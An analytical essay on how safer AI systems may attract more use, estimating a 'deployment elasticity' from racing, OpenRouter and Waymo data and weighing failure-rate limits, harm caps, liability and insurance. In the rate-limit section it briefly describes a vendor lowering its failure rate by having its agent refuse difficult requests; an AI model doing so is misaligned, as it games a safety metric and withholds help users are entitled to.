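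In NASCAR data from 1972 to 1993, making cars 10% safer led to about 2% more reckless driving, according to Building Speed's *NASCAR Drivers’ Risky Behavior and the Peltzman Effect* (2015). Suppose that "10% safer" means 10% fewer injuries per crash, and that crashes rise by the full 2%. Injuries then fall to 0.90 × 1.02 = 0.918 of their former level, so the extra crashes cancel 18% of the expected reduction (the rebound). Andrew Maness's later study of 662 races from 1994 to 2013 put the increase in reckless driving as high as 3.8%, according to Sex Drugs Economics (2014). The same calculation gives a rebound of 34%. Crashes increased in both periods, but drivers kept most of the safety gain.

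Pope and Tollison (2010), in *Rubbin' Is Racin'*, used NASCAR's requirement that drivers wear a head and neck restraint as a natural experiment. Serious injuries to drivers almost disappeared, but accidents per race increased, and so did the danger to spectators and pit crews. Similarly, when a company expands its use of AI, other people may bear the added risk. The study's main weakness is that NASCAR also introduced other safety measures, including new barriers and a redesigned car, so a comparison over time may not isolate the restraint's effect.

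Formula One drivers seem to have responded more strongly. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* found that the safety changes of 1963 to 1973 left the number of driver casualties unchanged on average, again a rebound of about 100%.

Racing drivers compete for prizes by taking risks, so they may respond more strongly than commuters do. NZ Initiative's *Does society's suppression of risk actually increase risk-taking behaviour?* also advises caution about the NASCAR result. The result is even less useful for estimating ε, because the organizers decide how long a race is, so safer cars can't lead anyone to drive more laps. These studies show that people often offset part of a safety gain, and occasionally all of it, by taking more risks, but they don't measure volume.

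Other evidence on volume is thin. The Melbourne pedestrian data implied an ε of a few hundredths at most. Drivers travel further when fuel costs less, with a typical rebound of 10% to 30%, but they are responding to cheaper driving rather than safer driving.

### What AI customers do when prices fall

*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) estimates how the use of AI models responds to their price. It uses data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can buy access to hundreds of models. Several companies often sell the same open-source model there at different prices, so prices can be compared while model quality stays the same.

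The estimate uses 32,539 observations, each covering one provider's sales of one model on one day. A 1% lower price was associated with 1.11% more tokens, with a standard error of 0.22 and a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.7 to 1.5. Without adjusting for differences between models, the figure was only 0.55, because better models are both more expensive and more popular.

Even the elasticity of 1.11 mainly reflects competition between sellers. Suppose one provider cuts its price by 10% and sells 11% more tokens, with 8 percentage points of the increase coming from rival providers and 3 from new use. If every provider made the same cut, customers would have no reason to switch, and total use would rise by only about 3%, giving an elasticity of 0.3 for the whole market. OpenRouter also lets customers use software that chooses providers for them and favors low prices, so some of the switching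 may happen without a person deciding to switch.

Demirer and colleagues conclude that the whole market's response is well below 1.11, at least in the short run. They leave open a larger response over several years, as companies work out what to use AI for.

This price elasticity differs from ε because it measures tokens rather than actions, and the response to the seller's price rather than to the failure rate. The method also compares sellers of the same model, whose failure rates should be nearly identical, so it removes the differences in failure rate needed to estimate ε.

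Price elasticity can still be connected to ε through the full price of an action, which includes expected losses from failures. If those losses make up a tenth of the full price, even a price elasticity of 1.11 contributes only about 0.11 to ε. If they make up half, it contributes about 0.55. The market-wide figure would be lower in both cases. But longer tasks and jobs with minimum standards can add to the response, so ε could be higher than these numbers.

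Customers also seem to have spent much of the savings from falling prices on better models. The cheapest price for a model of GPT-4's ability fell about a thousandfold in two years, yet the average price customers paid per token stayed fairly constant in 2025. Many had moved to more capable models. They could likewise use a gain in reliability to attempt harder work instead of more of the same, which a simple count of actions would not show.

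### Switching between models

When a company releases a safer model and its use grows quickly, much of the growth may come from users switching from older models. In *Demand for LLMs*, Fradkin (2025) studied three releases on OpenRouter between January and April 2025. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet dropped immediately, while use of rival models showed no obvious change. When Google released Gemini 2.0 Flash, no comparable model lost users at the same time, so most of its use appeared to be new.

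In a later paper, Demirer and colleagues found the same contrast over a longer period. xAI's Grok Code Fast 1 gained a huge share of the market within a week without visibly reducing the use of other leading models. But it was free in a popular coding app, so its growth is weak evidence of how well it worked. Most of the other releases produced no unusual jump in total use.

Switching between models can inflate an estimate of ε. Suppose a developer replaces a model that takes 10 million actions a month with one that fails half as often, and the new model takes 13 million. Of these, 10 million moved from the old model, 1 million moved from a rival model that fails as often as the old one, and 2 million are new. In the developer's own records, actions grew by 30%, which implies an ε of 0.38. But 11 million of the actions would have happened anyway, and growth from 11 million to 13 million implies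 an ε of 0.24.

Switching can also reduce harm. The million actions that came from the rival look like growth in the developer's records, but they now fail half as often. If they had come from a safer rival, they would fail more often than before. Estimating total harm therefore requires tracking customers across all the models they use.

Fradkin's method compares use before and after a release, so anything else that happened at the same time could affect the result. A new model usually differs from its predecessor in price, speed and ability as well as reliability. Even when a release clearly added new use, the comparison can't identify which of these differences attracted it.

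### Two services at two dates

Companies sometimes publish enough data to show how volume and failures changed together, as in Enrico's figures for Waymo in Los Angeles County. At the pace recorded up to 5 October, crashes there would reach about 244 in 2026. Dividing crashes by crash rates gives a rough mileage for 2024 and 2026, assuming the 2023 rate still applied in 2024.

ChatGPT is a contrasting case. OpenAI reported about 700 million weekly users in August 2025 and 800 million in early October. Later that month, in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*, it estimated that an update had cut the rate of unsatisfactory replies in conversations about suicide and self-harm by 65%. If the number of such conversations grows in line with the number of users, the changes are:

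| | Waymo in Los Angeles County, 2024–2026 | ChatGPT, August–October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Volume (V) | 1.2 million to 41 million miles a year | 14% more weekly users |
| Failure rate (p) | 57 to 6 crashes per million miles | 65% lower |
| Failures (V × p) | 69 to 244 crashes a year | 60% lower |
| Growth in V divided by growth in 1/p (in logarithms) | 1.6 | 0.13 |

The Waymo column depends heavily on the assumed crash rate for 2024. If that rate had been 20 crashes per million miles, mileage would have grown 12-fold instead of 34-fold, and the last figure would be about 2. It would also be above 1 for any higher starting rate, because crashes rose while the crash rate fell.

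Both figures in the last row include independent growth, so neither is an estimate of ε. Waymo would have added some of its miles without a better safety record, though it might have lost permission to operate if its record had been poor.

OpenAI's update can't explain ChatGPT's growth to 800 million users, because the company introduced it only days before announcing that figure, when nearly all the growth had already happened. People also have many reasons to use a chatbot that are unrelated to how it handles a crisis. The fall in failures still matters, since use grew far too little over those months to cancel it. But we can't tell from these figures whether people will later rely on ChatGPT more because it handles these conversations better.

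The same problem affects AI use in general. According to Fradkin, daily use on OpenRouter grew from about 50 billion tokens to over 250 billion between January and April 2025. If failure rates had halved in those three months, ε would have to be 2.3 for reliability to explain the whole increase. If reliability had improved by 10%, ε would have to be 17. Other causes, such as new customers and new abilities, almost certainly explain most of the growth.

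### Measuring rare failures

An estimate of ε also needs a good measurement of reliability, which becomes harder to get as failures become rarer. Suppose that an agent passes every one of n independent tests. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible, we can ask which rate would produce such a clean record only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

For large n, the answer is very close to p = 3/n. This gives:

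| Tests without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate (95% confidence) | Failures that rate would cause in a billion actions |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3 million |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 30,000 |
| 10 million | 0.00003% | 300 |

A perfect score on 100,000 tests is therefore compatible with up to 30,000 failures in a billion actions. It is also compatible with none.

Comparing two versions of an agent is harder still. Suppose the old version fails 16 times in 100,000 tests and the new version 4 times. The best estimate is a fourfold rise in reliability, but with so few failures the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.3-fold to 12-fold. If customers doubled their use in response, ε could be anywhere from 0.28 to 2.4. At the middle estimate of 0.5, the improvement halved total failures, but the interval also includes a large backfire, in which total failures rise. The example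 assumes we know exactly how much use grew and why, so all of this uncertainty comes from measuring the failure rate.

Tests can also miss failures that depend on an unusual request. If one request in a million always makes a model fail, 100,000 random tests have about a 10% chance of including such a request. A billion requests in deployment would include about a thousand of them.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to forecast a model's behavior at up to 1,000 times as many requests as were tested. For each test request, the researchers estimate the probability that the model will respond dangerously, even if that probability is tiny. They found that the highest probability in a set of requests rises predictably as the set gets larger, and they extend this pattern to make their forecasts. The forecasts covered help with making dangerous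 chemicals and attempts by a model to gain power.

The method assumes that real requests resemble the tested ones. This is a serious limitation here because users who trust a safer model may give it different work. A forecast that is accurate for last year's requests could therefore underestimate the failure rate on next year's.

Rabanser and colleagues show how much a failure rate can depend on testing conditions, which testing each task once under ideal conditions would not reveal. They run the same task several times, then repeat it with reworded instructions, rearranged data and simulated faults in the agent's tools. An agent that succeeds at a task nine times out of ten scores 0.64 for consistency on their scale, and one that succeeds half the time scores zero.

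The choice of reliability measure also affects the trend. Recent models in the study improved much more at following rules than in overall reliability. The overall score combines consistency, robustness and the ability to predict failures, so it can't be converted into 1/p. Measuring reliability by rule-breaking would show a much larger improvement than using the overall score, and would give a smaller elasticity for the same growth in use.

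Some evidence suggests that unreliability limits how much people use AI. Rabanser and colleagues cite an Anthropic study of more than 80,000 people around the world, in which unreliability and the work of checking for errors were the most common concern. But people may use a product heavily while complaining about it, so the survey can't show how much more they would use a more reliable one.

### An experiment that could measure ε

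A developer could estimate ε by giving a more reliable agent to a random selection of its business customers. The two groups would need agents with the same abilities, speed and price. One way to arrange this is to use the same model for everyone and add an automatic check that blocks mistaken actions for only one group. The developer would pay for the check and add an equal delay for the other group. If R is reliability, then

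ε = (difference in ln V) / (difference in ln R)

where each difference is between the averages of the two groups.

The developer should assign whole companies to each group, because colleagues share work and would notice if their agents behaved differently. It should also count the actions each company takes with other developers' models. Demirer and colleagues found that most companies using several models on Microsoft's cloud service did more than 90% of their work with one of them. Records from a single developer might so capture most of a company's use, but they would not show switching between developers, which could bias the result.

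To measure the failure rate, the developer could have people check a random sample of actions from both groups. It should also run both versions on a fixed set of tasks. If customers respond to the safer agent by giving it harder work, its failure rate in use will fall by less than its failure rate on the fixed tasks. Calculating R from the fixed tasks separates the improvement from customers' response to it.

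The number of companies needed depends on how much growth in use varies between them. Suppose this growth has a standard deviation of 0.8 in logarithms, so that a typical company's use might grow by a factor 2.2 times larger or smaller than the average. Estimating ε to within 0.2 would then take about 250 companies in each group if the check halves the failure rate, but only about 24 if it cuts the failure rate tenfold. However, the larger improvement gives only an average over a wide range, which could hide a sudden jump in use when an agent becomes reliable enough for a new job. Testing several levels of reliability would help to reveal such jumps.

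Customers can respond only to an improvement they notice. To test whether this matters, the developer could tell half the companies in each group their agent's measured failure rate and leave the others to learn from experience. If the informed companies responded much more, ε would depend on publicity as well as safety. A company might also respond to good news about an agent that hadn't improved, as Claude Code's users may have done when they gave it longer stretches of work.

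The experiment should last at least several months, and preferably more than a year. Building Speed describes Sweden's switch from driving on the left to driving on the right in 1967. Car insurance claims fell by 40%, presumably because drivers were being careful, but returned to normal after six weeks. Road deaths took two years to return to their earlier level. Companies may adapt even more slowly, since they have to change budgets, contracts and jobs before they can hand over more work.

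Withholding a safer agent from half of the customers for a year would be hard to justify if the failures were serious. The developer could instead release it in stages, to companies in a random order. Cohen and Einav used a similar situation, in which states adopted seat-belt laws at different times. Staging limits how long anyone has to wait, but it also gives the developer less time to compare the groups.

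An experiment with individual companies would still miss some of the response. A regulator might allow agents to do a category of work only after the entire industry became safer, and a company might use agents more because its rivals did. To include these effects, researchers would have to introduce the improvement to whole industries or regions at different times and compare total use. The estimate would cover more of the response but be less precise, because there are far fewer industries or regions than companies to compare.

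## What total harm implies for regulation

A regulator who knew ε exactly would still have to decide whether the extra use was worth the harm. People run AI agents because they gain something from them, so total harm can rise while people become better off overall.

### When more harm is still an improvement

An extra action is worth having if its benefit, b, exceeds its cost, c, plus its expected harm to everyone:

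b > c + p × s

Suppose that an agent performs 10,000 actions a month and that each failure does $100 of harm. Its failure rate falls from 1% to 0.1%, and its users respond with 20 times as many actions. Failures double from 100 to 200, so harm rises from $10,000 to $20,000. Whether this is an improvement depends on what the 190,000 extra actions are worth, after the cost of computing and review:

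| Average value of an extra action | Value of the extra use | Harm from the extra use | Harm avoided on the first 10,000 actions | Overall change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 cents | $38,000 | $19,000 | $9,000 | +$28,000 |
| 7 cents | $13,300 | $19,000 | $9,000 | +$3,300 |
| 4 cents | $7,600 | $19,000 | $9,000 | −$2,400 |

At 7 cents, the extra use does more harm than good, because each extra action carries 10 cents of expected harm. The reliability gain still leaves people better off overall, but they would benefit more if something limited the extra use. At 4 cents, people would have been better off with the old, less reliable agent.

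Economists make the same argument about energy. In *The Rebound Effect and Energy Efficiency Policy*, Gillingham, Rapson and Wagner (2015) point out that people run an efficient air conditioner for longer because they value the cool air. This rebound makes society worse off only if the harm to others, such as pollution from a dirty power plant, outweighs the users' gain. Gillingham and colleagues therefore think policies designed to reduce rebound are probably counterproductive.

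Low rebound isn't always good either. If rebound is low because a safety rule made agents more expensive, people have lost some use they valued.

Who bears the harm determines how far a deployer's own choices can go wrong. Deployers who are free to choose their volume keep adding actions until the next one is worth only what it costs them. If they pay for all the harm, every action they add is worth having. If other people bear a fraction x of the harm, and severity is fixed, a small gain in reliability makes society better off when

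ε × x < 1

A 1% gain removes 1% of the harm from existing actions and adds ε% more actions. The only cost that the deployer ignores when adding them is the fraction x of their harm. If ε is 1.3 and other people bear half the harm, ε × x is 0.65, so society gains even though total harm rises. If other people bear all of it, any backfire makes society worse off. (The test is too strict where a regulator or public distrust had been holding use back, since the extra actions are then worth more than they cost the deployer.)

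Some extra use also prevents harm by replacing riskier human work. Waymo's cars crashed 68% less often than human drivers in the study that TechSpot reported, so an extra robotaxi mile reduces total crashes if it has more than a 32% chance of replacing a human-driven mile. Nearly half of Waymo's miles in California carry no passenger. If only the miles with passengers can replace human driving, about two-thirds of them would have to do so for total crashes to fall. That share is lower when robotaxis replace ordinary taxis, which also drive empty between fares.

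Adding up gains and losses can hide who receives them. The $28,000 gain in the example could consist of large benefits to the agent's users and $20,000 of harm to people who never used it, and a net gain does not mean those people are compensated. Catastrophic risks are also hard to measure. A one-in-a-trillion chance per action of a $100 billion disaster adds the same 10 cents of expected harm, but confirming a rate that low would take about three trillion tests without a failure. Human extinction has no meaningful price. A regulator could reasonably accept more small, compensated losses in exchange for useful work and still set a separate limit on the chance of disaster.

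### Limits on the failure rate

The simplest safety rule forbids any system that fails more than, say, once in 10,000 actions. This rule lowers the failure rate but does not limit how many actions the system takes, so a system at the limit does ten times the harm if it takes ten times as many actions. A limit on a company's average failure rate can even raise total harm.

Holland, Hughes and Knittel (2009) proved the equivalent result for low carbon fuel standards, which limit the carbon emitted per unit of energy across all the fuel a company sells. A company can comply by selling less gasoline or more ethanol, and it makes the most money by doing both. Ethanol also emits carbon, so total emissions rise if ethanol sales grow enough. The proof applies to any policy that limits a rate when its goal is to limit a total.

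Suppose that a company's agents perform 100,000 risky actions a month, of which 2% fail, and 50,000 routine ones, of which 0.5% fail. A new rule limits the average failure rate to 1%. The company could comply in several ways:

| Response | Risky actions | Routine actions | Average failure rate | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the rule | 100,000 | 50,000 | 1.5% | 2,250 |
| Cut risky work | 25,000 | 50,000 | 1% | 750 |
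| Do some of both | 60,000 | 120,000 | 1% | 1,800 |
| Add routine work | 100,000 | 200,000 | 1% | 3,000 |

The rule works like a tax on actions that fail more often than the limit and a subsidy on actions that fail less often. Suppose each failure does $20 of harm, and the company would pay $20 for permission to have one more. If the limit is 1%, a risky action that fails 2% of the time costs the company an extra $20 × (2% − 1%), or 20 cents. A routine action that fails 0.5% of the time earns it $20 × (1% − 0.5%), or 10 cents, because it makes room for more risky work. But routine actions do harm too, so a direct charge of $20 per failure would add 10 cents to the cost of a routine action and 40 cents to that of a risky one.

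In both cases, the direct charge is 20 cents higher, so a regulator could correct the rate limit by adding a 20-cent levy on every action, much as Holland and colleagues show that a fuel tax can correct a carbon standard. The regulator could also use another of their remedies and divide failures by past output instead of current output. A limit of 1% of last year's 150,000 actions allows 1,500 failures, however much routine work the company adds.

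Their simulations of American gasoline and ethanol suggest that a carbon standard is unlikely to raise emissions in practice. Under one set of assumptions, cutting carbon per unit of energy by 10% reduced emissions by 45%. The standard's main weakness was its cost of $307 to $2,272 per ton of carbon dioxide avoided. The version based on past output achieved the same reduction for $60 to $868 per ton. Routine AI work may be easier to expand than ethanol production, which would make a rise in total harm more likely, but nobody has tested this.

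This effect is also separate from rebound. Holland and colleagues note that drivers don't pay for carbon, so cleaner fuel gives them no direct reason to drive more. A limit on AI harm per action could increase total harm both by subsidizing routine work and by making each action more attractive to customers.

Companies can also meet a rate limit by avoiding hard cases. In South Africa, pass rates in the school-leaving exam rose after 1997, but the number of students who passed fell slightly. Researchers cited by Holland and colleagues attribute this partly to how schools responded to pressure over their pass rates. An AI vendor could similarly lower its failure rate by having its agent refuse difficult requests. This would reduce failures, but customers would lose help with some of the tasks where they most wanted it.

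### Caps on total harm

A cap on total harm directly limits the product of volume, failure rate and severity (V × p × s). If severity stays fixed, the failure rate has to fall as fast as volume grows, so if volume doubles every year, the failure rate must halve every year.

The task is harder if reliability itself attracts more use. If independent growth multiplies volume by 1 + n in a year, reliability must rise by a factor of

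(1 + n)^(1/(1 − ε))

to keep total harm constant. With independent growth of 100%, this gives:

| Deployment elasticity (ε) | Reliability gain needed each year |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2-fold |
| 0.3 | 2.7-fold |
| 0.5 | 4-fold |
| 0.8 | 32-fold |
| 1 or more | No gain is enough |

A company that can't improve safety fast enough has to limit use by raising prices or turning work away. The regulator doesn't need to know ε, since the company has to adjust until it meets the cap.

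Once demand exceeds what the cap allows, however, a reliability gain no longer lowers harm. A company allowed 100 failures a month can sell twice as many actions if it halves its failure rate, and it probably will. The whole safety gain then goes to extra use, so a regulator who wants some of it to reduce harm has to tighten the cap over time.

A separate cap for each company also lets the total grow as more companies enter the market. If ten companies may each cause 100 failures, an eleventh raises the permitted total from 1,000 to 1,100. One cap for the whole industry avoids this, and companies could trade their allowances so that those with the cheapest safety measures make the largest reductions.

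Caps work best for failures that are frequent and easy to count. A company near its limit has a strong reason to hide incidents. A cap on catastrophes would have to apply to estimated risk, as in the $1 billion calculation by Anterola and colleagues, because counting actual catastrophes would mean waiting for one to happen.

### Liability

Courts can influence how much AI companies deploy without setting a limit, if they make companies pay for all the harm they cause. Under strict liability, a company pays whether or not it was careful, while under negligence it pays only if it took less care than the law requires. Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, shows that both rules can make people careful, but only strict liability also gives them a reason to limit a dangerous activity.

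Under negligence, a careful driver does not have to pay for an accident, so he has no reason to give up a trip taken on a whim, even though each trip puts pedestrians at risk. Competition among taxi companies likewise brings fares down to the cost of running a careful taxi. Strict liability adds the expected cost of injuries to pedestrians to the fare, so people take fewer taxis.

In the notation used here, Shavell measures welfare as

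B(V) − V × (c + p × s)

where B(V) is the total benefit of all the actions. More care raises c and lowers p × s. Under strict liability, the company's costs are the same as society's, so it chooses both the right amount of care and the right volume. Under negligence, p × s is missing from the price, so volume is too high.

Suppose that a company can give its agent a basic check or a thorough one. With the basic check, an action costs $1.10 and does 20 cents of expected harm to strangers. With the thorough check, it costs $1.20 and does 11 cents of harm. The basic check is better for society, since its total cost is $1.30 instead of $1.31. If customers buy 1.5% less for every 1% rise in price, the rules compare as follows:

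| Rule | Price | Actions | Harm to strangers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability (company chooses the basic check) | $1.30 | 100,000 | $20,000 |
| Negligence, basic check required | $1.10 | 128,500 | $25,700 |
| Negligence, thorough check required | $1.20 | 112,800 | $12,400 |

With the same basic check, negligence leads to 28% more actions and 28% more harm than strict liability. Courts can partly offset this by requiring more care than would otherwise be worthwhile, as Shavell recommends when courts can't control the number of actions. In the example, requiring the thorough check leaves society about $1,300 better off than requiring the basic one, but about $1,800 worse off than under strict liability. Harm is lowest with the thorough check, but it costs 10 cents more per action than the basic check and prevents only 9 cents more harm.

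To treat excessive use as negligence, courts would have to decide how many miles a person should drive, or how many tasks a company should give its agents, and Shavell doubts that they could do this well. Even a limit on each company's volume would not be enough, because too many companies might enter the industry. Under a negligence rule, companies also have too little reason to take precautions that courts don't examine, which could include safety research.

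American courts generally require an activity to be both highly dangerous and uncommon before they impose strict liability for the harm it causes, according to *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities* (Shavell, 2018). Blasting with explosives qualifies, while driving, hunting and moving hazardous substances usually fall under negligence because they are common. Shavell found no other country that requires the activity to be uncommon, and he argues that the requirement is backwards because a dangerous activity causes more accidents when many people engage in it. If courts applied it to AI agents, strict liability could become harder to impose as agents spread, which is when control over volume matters most. The requirement does not apply to defective products, so the outcome may depend on whether courts treat an agent as a product or its use as an activity.

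The choice between negligence and strict liability matters less when the victims are the customers. If customers know how often an agent fails, they add their own expected losses to its price and buy the right amount under either rule. If they underestimate the risk, they buy too much under negligence. Strict liability corrects this mistake if money can compensate for the loss.

### Higher elasticity, lower harm

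Deployers who pay for failures respond more strongly to a reliability gain, which can make strict liability look perverse. But as the translation company showed, they start from a much lower volume. Suppose that company would translate 100,000 pages a month if it paid nothing for its mistakes:

| Failure rate | Pages if it pays nothing | Mistakes | Pages if it pays $100 per mistake | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
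| 10% | 100,000 | 10,000 | 7,200 | 720 |
| 1% | 100,000 | 1,000 | 46,700 | 467 |
| 0.1% | 100,000 | 100 | 90,000 | 90 |

As the failure rate falls from 10% to 1%, the company that pays expands more than sixfold, but it still makes fewer mistakes than the other company in every row. Its elasticity is high because the falling failure rate gradually lifts a restraint that the other company never had.

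A regulator should therefore not try to lower ε by protecting deployers from the cost of failures. Liability can have other drawbacks, though. In Tsoy's model, for example, it can reduce investment in safety.

Liability also deters less when companies can't pay for the harm they cause. If a company has $1 billion in assets and its agent could cause a $10 billion disaster, the company stands to lose at most a tenth of the harm. It then has too little reason to limit either the risk per action or the number of actions, even under strict liability.

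### What insurance does to volume

An insurer can pass a reliability gain on to the user through a lower premium. Suppose the translation company's insurer charges $1.25 a page, $1 to cover expected mistakes and 25 cents for its own expenses. Computing costs another $1, so the full price of a page is $2.25. If the failure rate falls tenfold and the insurer reduces the premium to match, the full price falls to about $1.13. The company then translates 2.1 times as many pages, but total failures still drop by 79%.

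A fixed annual premium would remove this response, but with worse results. An extra page would then cost the company only the $1 of computing, so from the start it would translate 2.4 times as many pages as it would at $2.25 per page, and make 2.4 times as many mistakes at the original failure rate. Charging per action gives an insured deployer nearly the same reason to limit its use as one that pays for its own losses.

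Insurers can do more than set prices. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) describes insurers that monitor their customers, write safety codes, pay for safety research and refuse cover to companies that don't follow good practice. They can also make customers pay part of each loss, and some lobby governments for stricter rules. For AI agents, an insurer could cover irreversible actions only if a person approved them, which would limit the severity of harm. It could also cap the number of actions it covers each month until a new agent has built up a record.

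Insurance also weakens a company's reason to be careful, because someone else pays for its failures. Insurers reduce harm only if their efforts more than make up for this effect, called moral hazard, and they don't always succeed. Trout cites critics who found insurers charging too little to win customers, or encouraging box-ticking that protected companies from lawsuits without preventing harm.

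Trout expects the greatest benefit for catastrophic accidents that harm people outside the market, since customers do little to punish developers for those risks in advance. The paper proposes requiring the main AI developers to insure against catastrophes through a single specialized insurer, ideally one they own together. A shared insurer would have no rivals to undercut and could pay for safety research that benefits all its members. Trout works for a company that sells AI insurance, though it did not fund the research. The proposal depends on whether insurers can estimate the chance of events that have never happened.

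### What current laws limit

The main AI laws rely mostly on plans and reports. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply to developers of the most capable AI models. According to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026), SB 53 requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. The New York law takes effect on January 1, 2027, and sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. Neither law limits failure rates, user numbers or total yearly harm.

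Both laws focus on catastrophic risks, which Anterola and colleagues summarize as those that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage. SB 53 counts property damage only from a single incident, so a million separate losses of $1,000 wouldn't reach the threshold, even though they add up to $1 billion. Greater use of ordinary agents could cause this kind of harm without any one failure attracting attention.

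The EU AI Act comes closer to regulating rates and volumes. It requires high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, which limits their error rate but doesn't specify a number. It also bans a few uses outright, such as some kinds of social scoring, which sets their permitted volume at zero. The number of users is one criterion for deciding which general-purpose models pose a systemic risk. Developers of those models have extra duties to assess and reduce risk, but the Act does not limit how much people may then use them.

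Since the laws leave so much to developers' own frameworks, the thresholds in those frameworks matter too. Anterola and colleagues compared the thresholds for cyberattacks. OpenAI's depend on what a model can do, so they would not change if the model's use grew a hundredfold. Google DeepMind's refers to "additional expected harm at severe scale", which depends on volume. Anthropic's policy of February 2026 contained no cyber threshold.

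Incident reports would be more useful if developers also had to report how many actions their systems took and how severe each incident was. A regulator could then track V, p and s separately and see which one needed attention.

### Safety work that invites less compensation

People who work on safety can also choose projects that give developers less reason to take new risks. *Notes on risk compensation* offers advice on this, assuming that the only goal is to survive, so the benefits of extra use don't count.

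Trammell advises choosing areas where developers will take a long time to respond. A drawback of concentrating on systems that developers will release anyway is that other people may already be working on them, so an extra researcher may mostly do work that someone else would have done.

A developer's response also depends on how well it would do without AI. When S is 10 in Trammell's model, a 1% increase in safety work raises capability by 1.1% if k, the value of life without AI, is 1, but by 2% if k is 5. A developer that is comfortable without AI therefore compensates more for improvements that make greater capability safer. Trammell suggests that this might apply more to the United States than to China, because the United States is richer, but adds that the comparison could go the other way. The conclusion reverses for improvements that mainly make less capable systems safer, because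 a developer with a high k is more willing to settle for a less capable system.

Developers respond to how safe they believe their systems are, so the best projects reduce risk by more than they appear to. A secret improvement would be the extreme case, but a developer usually has to know about a safety method to use it. A commenter on the post draws a more practical lesson, which is to correct the record when a project has achieved less than people think.

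Trammell also suggests policies that both require more safety work and limit capability. In the earlier example with k = 1, raising S from 2 to 10 cut the chance of survival from 61% to 41%. If a rule had kept C at 1, the same safety work would have raised the chance to 90%.
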